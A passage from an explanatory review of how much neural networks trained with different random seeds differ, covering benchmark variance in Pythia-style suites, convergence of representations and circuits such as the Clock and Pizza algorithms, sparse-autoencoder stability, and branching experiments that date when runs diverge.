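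The researchers also trained probes for grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The probes worked about equally well on every seed of a given size, and their scores improved at the same stages of training. Different runs hold similar information, though equal probe scores don't show that they store it in the same way. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, are also similar across runs. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives an agreement score of 0.78 between a run and the average of its nine siblings at 14 million parameters, and about 0.95 at 160 million.

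### Two runs with loss spikes

The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size and found only these two. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

At every checkpoint, the researchers computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each model size into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two unusual runs entered the third state too early, never moved from there to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier states as their accuracy dropped sharply.

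The weights began to deviate long before the scores did, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, which is too late to stop a bad run early. Their prediction explained 99% of the variance between the ten seeds, but they fitted it to only ten points, two of which were far from the rest. For the stable 160-million-parameter models, the same method explained 3% of the variance.

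Chance caused these two failures, but a developer could detect them from the training error and ordinary tests. The differences between fine-tuned models that followed different rules were harder to see because the models had equal scores. Both failed runs were at the largest model size, but two runs are too few to show that larger models fail more often.

### Starting weights and data order

For the 160-million-parameter model, van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs that separate the two main sources of randomness. Three differ from the original run only in their starting weights, and the other three differ only in their data order.

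Changing the data order in these runs also changes the training sequences. Pythia's software shuffles whole documents, joins them end to end, and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Suppose document A has 1,500 tokens and document B has 3,000. If A comes first, the first sequence contains all of A and the first 549 tokens of B. The second sequence begins at B's 550th token, so the model has to predict what follows without seeing B's opening. If B comes first, its first 2,049 tokens form one sequence, and the model sees the opening as context. Because the sequences in one run need not appear in another, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

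A difference between two of the data-order runs can therefore come from when the text appeared in training or from the context around it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage. The pattern was highly consistent between runs that differed only in starting weights, and perhaps slightly less so between runs that differed in data order. The broad changes over time were the same in both cases.

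Heineman and colleagues compared the same two sources, starting weights and data order, using their billion-parameter models. Scores changed a lot between seeds on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. The benchmarks that varied most between starting weights, or between data orders, were mostly those on which a single run's score also fluctuated most over its last checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.82$ and $0.86$). One billion-parameter run's score on a science test varied over a range of 1.7 points during its final 30 checkpoints. Much of the spread in benchmark scores between seeds may therefore be the same kind of fluctuation seen within a single run, and comparing only final scores can't separate the two.

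### Seed variance at 7 billion parameters

Madaan and colleagues measured the spread between their ten large models on 13 benchmarks. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with the seed variance averaged over all 21 checkpoints. The last column shows the standard deviation expected if every run had the same chance of success on every question and answered each independently.

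| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | If answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.43 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.09 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
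| MMLU (exam questions, answered by letter) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, scored by the text of the answers | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

On most of these benchmarks, the runs' scores varied less than they would if the answers were independent. This is normal, because the same questions are easy or hard for all the runs. On BIG-Bench Hard and the standard version of MMLU, the scores varied more, which means a run that did well on some questions tended to do well on others.

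The MMLU result shows how easily a benchmark can create such a difference. In the standard version, the model must name the letter of the right option, and these models were still guessing at the end of training. One possible cause of the extra spread is that each run favoured particular letters. When Madaan and colleagues instead scored the same questions by which answer text the model gave the highest probability, the spread between seeds fell by more than half and scores rose steadily during training.

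In other experiments at similar scale, the variation between runs also depended on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly between runs on most benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed, but it was relatively stable on HellaSwag, as Madaan and colleagues also found. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three ordinary pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed. The runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tasks, while their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, varied by 1.6 points.

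### Four phases of convergence

Benchmarks compare models on a few thousand questions, but pretraining teaches a model to predict every token in a text. Fehlauer and colleagues therefore compared the predictions directly. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the average KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, from the first step to step 128,000. It followed the same course at every size:

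| Phase | Steps | Similarity of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All runs give nearly equal probability to every token, so they start out alike |
| Convergence | 16 to 256 | The runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is |
| Divergence | 256 to 2,000 | The runs quickly become less alike as they begin to use the preceding text |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | The runs gradually become more alike, especially the larger ones |

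The models' prediction error fell throughout training, even during the divergence phase, so each run was getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from the others. Runs that matched that distribution exactly would make identical predictions, so in principle they share an endpoint. But the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun, and Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that these models do not converge to a shared solution.

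The turn at step 2,000 coincides with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these may stabilise training. The learning rate is a simpler possible explanation. It climbs during the first steps of Pythia's training and begins to fall at around step 2,000, and smaller weight changes alone might let the runs settle. But the learning rate can't explain everything, because the three smallest models shared a schedule and still differed in how far they converged.

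The tendency of larger models to reconverge faster may be stronger than the measurements suggest. The five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues chose include seed 3, whose 410-million-parameter run is one of the two with loss spikes. That run is in four of the ten possible pairs, and a failed run will usually differ more from healthy runs than healthy runs differ from one another.

Convergence also varied between words. For common tokens, the runs stayed fairly close together after step 256. For rare tokens, they ended up further apart than they were before training. Nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more than function words such as "the" and "of". The runs gave almost the same prediction where the next token only completed a word, as "ptions" does, with a KL divergence of 0.01. The fragment "LEY" was at the other extreme, at 2.87.

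On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the runs went through broadly the same phases as in the main experiment. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but they have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so the first two phases can't be seen. The main experiment and these two checks used only English text.

### Disagreement in larger models

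Larger models reconverge faster, but this does not establish that very large models would end up the same. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how disagreement depends on size, using PolyPythias, *DataDecide* and a third family with several seeds called Delphi. Their measure starts by pooling the predictions of two runs into one, with

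$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)}$$

for each possible next token $y$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The pooled prediction has a lower error than the two runs have on average, and the size of the improvement shows how much they disagree.

Suppose one run gives two tokens the probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and another gives them (0.5, 0.5). The pooled prediction is about (0.67, 0.33). Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If the first token is correct, the runs' average error is 0.458 and the pool's is 0.405. If the second is correct, the errors are 1.151 and 1.099. Pooling reduces the error by 0.053 in both cases, so the improvement depends only on the predictions. It would be zero if the runs agreed.

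Disagreement fell slowly with the number of parameters $N$, roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.14 and 0.20 for the families that differ only in seed. A model ten times larger shows 27% to 37% less disagreement, and if the trend continued, a model a thousand times larger would still have a quarter to two-fifths of the smaller model's disagreement.

As models grew, the errors that all runs share fell faster than the disagreement between runs. In one *DataDecide* family, a tenfold increase in size reduced shared error by 42% and disagreement by 31%. Differences between runs therefore make up a larger part of the remaining error as models grow. This comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of how much of the text no model could ever predict, but the decline in disagreement does not.

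Adding training data reduced disagreement between runs less than adding parameters did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained a family of small character-level models, and after an initial stage the models' disagreement hardly changed as the training set grew. In *DataDecide* models, disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. In Pythia models, disagreement shrank more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict, which fits the lasting divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found on rare words.

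### Convergence or moderate agreement

Van der Wal and colleagues describe language modelling as "largely stable", while Fehlauer and colleagues, studying the same runs, find that small models never converge. They reach different conclusions partly because they use different measures. An average score can stay stable while individual predictions vary, because the differences cancel out.

Several facts support the view that the runs are versions of one solution. They go through the same stages at the same times and learn similar information. The larger ones become more alike, and a kappa of 0.5 may be no lower than calibrated models of this accuracy would have. Much of the disagreement is also about rare words, which small models have had little chance to learn, and runs that differ only because they are guessing have not learned different rules.

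But some differences between pretraining runs look systematic. The pretraining seed affected how well BERT handled a whole class of HANS sentences, and fine-tuning did not remove the effect. Chang and colleagues saw a similar effect in the refusals of safety-trained *DataDecide* models. Gaps in what the models learned about rare words don't easily explain either result.

Jordan's test of whether a run's success on one input predicts its success on another would help decide between the two views, but on language models it would need many more runs than the current suites contain. If one pretraining run in twenty learned a different kind of solution, a set of ten runs would have a 60% chance of missing it, and a set of three would have an 86% chance. Ten similar runs are therefore good evidence about a recipe's usual outcome but weak evidence about rare ones.

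## Whether independent runs learn the same internal representations and circuits

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, use *universality* for the idea that separately trained networks learn the same internal parts. These parts may be features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, or circuits, which are groups of connected weights that do a particular job. If universality holds, what researchers learn about the internals of one network also applies to networks from other runs.

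*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways two networks can be alike. The networks may give the same outputs, follow the same steps to reach them, hold the same information in their activations, or have individual components that do the same job. Many of the conflicting findings concern different kinds of similarity.

### Evidence of convergence

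In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared copies of an image classifier trained from different random starting weights. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every copy and others did not. The copies also shared low-dimensional subspaces, meaning that groups of neurons carried the same information along different axes. For example, one network might represent a position on a map with a "north" neuron and an "east" neuron, while another uses a "north-east" neuron and a "north-west" neuron. No single neuron has an exact counterpart, but either pair can be calculated from the other.

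Language models share a more specific mechanism, the induction heads that may help the Pythia runs reconverge. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how these heads work. A head is one of several units that carry out attention in a layer. When "Marie" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Marie Curie", two heads together predict "Curie". The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Curie" is marked as coming after "Marie". The induction head, in a later layer, finds the token whose mark matches the current token and makes that token more likely to come next. Models with at least two layers developed induction heads early in training, during a short period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text.

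Other abilities also appear at predictable points in training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well the Pythia models separate the senses of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance jumped at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, and in the smallest model two attention heads began attending more to the modifier at about the same time. They reproduced their analysis of that model across all of its seeds. Similar timing is only weak evidence of similar internal mechanisms, because runs with the same training setup share a learning-rate schedule and tend to learn common patterns before rare ones.

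Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared whole networks. They trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters four times, changing the starting weights and the data order. For each token in a large text sample, they calculated 16 numbers, one per attention head, measuring whether that head helps predict the token or suppresses it. They then mapped each run's tokens, placing those with similar numbers close together.

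The four maps look very similar. Each has a long, thin body with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Repeated patterns, which induction heads predict, lie along one side, and spaces that follow other spaces form a separate fin. As it developed, the fin broke away from the body and rejoined it in two runs but not in the others. Two of the runs had two induction heads and the other two had one. The positions of these heads within their layer also differed, but that matters little because the order of heads is as arbitrary as the order of neurons.

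Some of the resemblance is unsurprising. In the run that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, a single axis accounts for 95% of the variation between tokens. The map is long because of this axis, which has tokens that most heads help to predict at one end and tokens that most heads suppress at the other. The matching stripes and fin are better evidence of convergence, although the researchers compared the maps by eye and used a tiny model.

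Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they differ by much more than a random seed, such as in design, training data and type of input. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, so a network that models either of them well enough should recover the same structure.

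To test this, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to check whether pictures that were close neighbours in a vision model had captions that were close neighbours in a language model. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* introduced the correction for wide layers described earlier. It found that much of the convergence on global measures such as CKA disappears after the correction, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remains.

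If the hypothesis is right, representations in very capable networks should depend little on accidents of training, but the networks' rules for acting on those representations could still differ, as with the two rules for fragile parcels.

### Clock and Pizza

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out the whole computation. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58, and found two algorithms that give the same answers.

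Earlier research had already found the *Clock* algorithm. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a circle of $p$ positions, it has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, with $a$ at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The angle $w = 2\pi k/p$ is the distance between consecutive numbers, and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, can differ from circle to circle. On an ordinary clock face $p = 12$, $k = 1$ and each hour is 30°.
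2. Multiply the coordinates to add the angles, using $\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$ and the matching formula for the sine. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock at 90°, and their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. Score every possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

The *Pizza* algorithm places the numbers on the same circle but never multiplies the inputs:

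1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle at $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$. All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, and the midpoint of 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, is at 195°, on the other side of the centre.
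3. Double the angle. Both 15° and 195° become 30°, the position of one o'clock. A network can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
4. Score every answer $c$, which gives $\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$.

The extra factor narrows the gap between the Pizza algorithm's score for the correct answer and its scores for the others when the inputs are far apart on the circle. On the clock face, the factor is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer gets the same score. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

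Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to weight every token equally. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by trying every possible input, which did not show how the neurons perform it.

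Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and how much of its ordinary attention it kept. Strong attention led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, with a sharp boundary that moved with width. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two. These results are mainly evidence of sensitivity to setup, since width and attention strength usually predicted which of the two algorithms a network learned. Because attention strength varied from run to run, the experiment does not show how often a new seed alone would change the algorithm. Some networks also found other solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings close enough to circles to count as either type, and Zhong and colleagues did not analyse the rest in detail.

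Two later papers argue that the difference is smaller than it looks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both algorithms to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the correct one. They also prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, so runs can settle on different frequencies and all succeed.

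Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. Using Zhong and colleagues' own published models, they examined the inputs to all neurons sharing a frequency. In the supposed Clock network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, this method could barely distinguish fixed attention from ordinary attention. A simpler design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, learned a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so they argue that all the designs use one family of shapes.

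This is good evidence that the networks begin their computation in the same way. It is less clear that they finish it the same way, because Zhong and colleagues had found that the distance between the inputs affected the final scores much more in one network than in the other. Agreement is also easier to find when the description is more abstract. For example, any two networks that add correctly share the description "adds the numbers".

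The networks in these comparisons give the same answer to all 3,481 possible questions, so their internal differences affect behaviour only when something disturbs them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on every pair of numbers certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. An undamaged network cannot be tested for a similar effect on unfamiliar inputs, because modular addition has none.

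### Families of circuits

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the arithmetic experiments to other mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession always gives an operation from the same set. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group, and the network must find the single shuffle equivalent to two given shuffles done in succession.

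Every group has a fixed list of *irreducible representations*, which are basic ways to write its operations as matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying the matrices for two operations gives the matrix for the combined operation. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks look up the matrices for the two shuffles, multiply them, and give each candidate answer a score that is highest when its matrix equals the product. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a different representation.

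They found this algorithm in two network designs on seven groups, with four seeds each. The runs differed in which representations they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them. In 50 runs on the card shuffles, the most common representations were one that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even and a four-dimensional one. Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The inductive bias made some representations much more likely than others, and the seed affected which of the likely ones a run learned. Chughtai and colleagues call this *weak universality*, in contrast to *strong universality*, in which every run would learn the same circuits.

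Researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks learn. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same experimental setup as Chughtai and colleagues but found no matrix multiplication in the networks. It proposes that neurons respond to *cosets*, sets of related operations such as all the shuffles that put the queen on top. The network then favours the answer that shares the most cosets with the correct result. This would produce the same correlations that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence of matrix multiplication. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) adds that the coset pattern guarantees correct answers only under further conditions, which the coset study did not explicitly check.

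Both accounts describe one kind of solution shared across runs. But if two teams can infer different algorithms from networks trained in the same way, a reported difference between two runs' algorithms may come from the method of analysis as much as from the runs themselves.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Researchers cannot yet work out the whole computation of a language model, so they look for individual parts that recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds and recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

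With so many neurons to choose from, some will match well by luck. To estimate how well, the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies. They counted a neuron as universal if its real matches exceeded its matches in the mixed copies by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but 4.16% for GPT-2 small.

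The universal neurons usually had clear roles. Some responded to a particular letter, one to the token after a comma, and one to medical text. Another made the years from 1700 to 2050 less likely as the next token. A neuron's closest match tended to be at a similar depth in the other network.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small during training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the threshold for calling a neuron universal. At the three-quarter checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6.

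They also found that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off other neurons did. They describe the comparison as removing all the non-universal neurons, about 95% of the total, and report minimal change. It would be very surprising if a language model could lose that many neurons with so little effect, and the paper is unclear about the size of the comparison group. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that the universal neurons are important.

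Independent runs can learn the same things even if only a small share of their neurons match. Two networks can hold the same information along different axes, and a search for matching neurons would miss it. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so a feature may have no neuron of its own in either network.

### Sparse autoencoders and their own seeds

*Sparse autoencoders* are small networks, trained on another network's activations, that are meant to find features individual neurons do not show. The encoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the activations and often has a recognisable meaning. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features this way, which might let them verify safety properties, such as that the model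 will never lie.

Counting shared features can be an unreliable way to compare two language models, because the count can be low even for a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on one layer of a fixed language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired up the features as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia with 160 million parameters and 30% in Llama 3 with 8 billion.

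The language model was the same, so none of this difference can come from it. If autoencoders trained on two different language models shared 35% of their features, that alone would not show that the models differed. Researchers would first need to know how much two autoencoders trained on the same model overlap, for each model, just as interpreting the disagreement rate between two language models requires knowing how often one model's answers differ when it answers twice.

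Sharing a random seed can also make results look too similar. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, so some of the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

The overlap between runs depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with more features and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which uses a penalty to discourage features from activating instead of fixing the number of active features, was more consistent. This may explain why earlier studies found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2, and why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed, although it compared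 only two seeds.

Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One that appeared with one seed responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that description as accurate. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. A single autoencoder therefore misses meaningful features, and they conclude that its features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not the only correct one.

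In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) investigated where the unmatched features come from. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. The average probability was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions and let several features match the same one.

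Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. Unstable features were more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones were more likely to respond to phrases and grammatical roles.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Li and colleagues had found something similar for neurons in image classifiers, where the shared subspace was also more reproducible than its axes. The autoencoders seem to differ largely because they describe the same region in different ways, so some of the apparent variation between language models may have the same source.

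### Reversed training order

Most of these studies change the random seed. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, changed the training history instead. He trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with identical starting weights in each pair. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

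Of 20 pairs of networks, 16 came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both networks at 97% or better. Mutlu measured the internal difference as 1 minus the average CKA score at two layers, so 0 means identical representations. It averaged 0.139 for these pairs. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference rose from 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates to 0.190 after 50,000, although accuracy by then differed by only 0.18 points. With so few pairs, the rise may be chance.

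The two networks held nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers' accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average. With 25 examples, the gap was about 1 point. Mutlu suggests that one arrangement of this information may be easier to learn from when there are few labels.

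The networks' mistakes were less alike than the paper's title suggests. After 50,000 shared updates, they had error rates of about 1.5% and 1.7% and disagreed on 2.9% of images. Two networks with those error rates can disagree on at most 3.2%, and calibrated runs would disagree on about 1.6%. Training order may therefore have had a lasting effect on behaviour that does not show up in accuracy.

The effect remained when both stages contained all ten digits and one showed them rotated by 90°, so it did not depend on teaching different digits in each stage. It was smaller, 0.115 instead of 0.155, in networks with an activation function that lets neurons keep learning when their input is negative. Mutlu treats this as only a hint about the cause, because the comparison used just five pairs.

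The study bears on the sixth item in Hebbar and Hubinger's list, sensitivity to early interventions, because the order of the first two stages was a deliberate choice. But Mutlu did not include pairs of runs that differed only in seed, so the effect of that choice can't be compared with chance variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen found that a tiny change to one weight made two runs diverge, so some of the 0.190 might appear between any two runs of this network.

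## Experiments that find when runs part ways

Retraining a network with a new seed shows how far apart two runs end up, but not when they separated. Branching experiments measure when this happens, which matters for audits. If chance can affect the rule a network learns only in the first 2% of training, a developer could examine the network soon after that and expect the finding to hold. An early examination is much less useful if chance can still change the rule halfway through.

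### How branching works

A branching experiment has five steps:

1. Train one network, the parent, for $k$ steps.
2. Copy its weights two or more times.
3. Train each copy to the end with different randomness, such as a different order of examples.
4. Compare the finished copies, usually by the loss barrier between them, which is the rise in error on the straight line between their weights.
5. Repeat with other values of $k$.

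The copies share only their starting weights if $k$ is 0 and are identical if $k$ is the last step. The experimenter looks for the smallest $k$ after which the copies reliably end up alike.

Suppose the parcel depot trains ten copies of a network from step 0, and six learn "red means fragile" while four learn "light means fragile". It then branches ten copies from one parent network at step 1,000, and all ten learn the red rule. At some point in the first 1,000 steps, chance therefore stopped affecting which rule this network would learn. The ten runs from step 0 would have revealed the mixture of rules, but not when a network's rule became fixed. Branching could in principle also show when an agent's goal became fixed. The experiment needs several parents, because copies of another parent might all learn the light rule.

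Hebbar and Hubinger reduced path dependence to two questions: how well one run predicts another, and how well the middle of a run predicts its end. Plain reruns address the first and branching addresses the second, so a full answer needs both kinds of experiment.

Copies can also differ for reasons unrelated to the question. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues control for several of these in their branching experiments on language models. Each branch inherits the parent's weights and the training algorithm's running averages, so the restart doesn't disturb training. The branch reads the remaining text in a new order, but in blocks arranged so that both networks have read the same text whenever the researchers compare them. The researchers also train an independent network, with the same learning rates but its own starting weights and data order, to show how much to expect unrelated runs to differ.

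### Early commitment in image classifiers

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) branched the training of five image classifiers into copies. They gave the copies different data orders and different random alterations of the images, then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the copies' final weights. They counted two copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along that line, and averaged the results over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

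When they branched at step 0, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, gave connected copies. For the other four, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. All four became connected when the researchers branched later:

| Network | Images | Point from which copies are connected | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start | Untrained | 1.7% |
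| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training | About 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% of training | About 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% of training | About 33% | 22% |

These times are based on error on test images. Measured by error on the training images, ResNet-50's copies became connected later, and Inception-v3's did not become connected at any point the researchers tried.

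Copies that branch later have less time to diverge, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for the full number of steps after branching, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

When their copies became connected, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their starting weights than to their final ones. Two copies of ResNet-20 that branched 3% of the way through training ended up far apart, separated by more than half the distance a network covers in all of training. Yet every network on the line between them was as accurate as they were.

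However, connected copies did not give more similar answers. For the handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 networks, Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two copies classified differently. The count was about the same whenever the copies branched, except that it fell gradually at the latest branching points for some versions of ResNet-20. Early training therefore determined the region of weight space in which a network finished, but not which borderline images it got wrong.

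The researchers found a different pattern in pruned networks. They trained ResNet-20 to the end, deleted the smallest weights until 16.8% were left, returned the remaining weights to their values at step $k$, and trained copies from there. With $k = 0$, the copies had an error rate of about 11% and disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images, as calibrated runs would. With $k = 1{,}000$, the copies were connected. They misclassified 850 images but disagreed on only about 350, so they were more alike than the $k = 0$ copies, even allowing for their better accuracy.

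### One bit and one weight

Summers and Dinneen's single altered weight, described in the first section, was one comparison between two runs. They repeated it many times, picking a different weight in each run and moving it to the nearest number the computer can represent. The table compares the resulting disagreement between runs with the disagreement when every source of randomness varied:

| Task | Runs | Everything random varies | One weight changes by one bit |
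|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 14-layer network | 100 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer network | 20 | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Next-word prediction, small language model | 100 | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 0.56% | 0.30% |

The tiny change produced clearly less disagreement only on the handwritten digits. The effect also needs at least one hidden layer. A linear classifier has a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest level, so its runs stay together. Changing one bit altered none of its test predictions. With one hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to between 0.14 and 0.28 percentage points.

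Summers and Dinneen also tested whether the start of training is especially sensitive. They trained 100 copies identically for a set number of passes through the data, then let one source of randomness vary. Even when the copies shared the first 50 of 500 passes, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as if they had differed from the beginning. This variation shrank only gradually as the shared period grew longer.

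This seems to conflict with the 3% date for ResNet-20, but Frankle and colleagues dated the choice of region, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of test scores, which depends on the borderline images. The number of disagreements Frankle and colleagues counted supports this reading, since it also stayed level long after the copies had become connected. A date from a branching experiment therefore applies only to the property measured. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, for example, how often the language model admitted failure was still not fixed halfway through training.

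### The chaotic early phase

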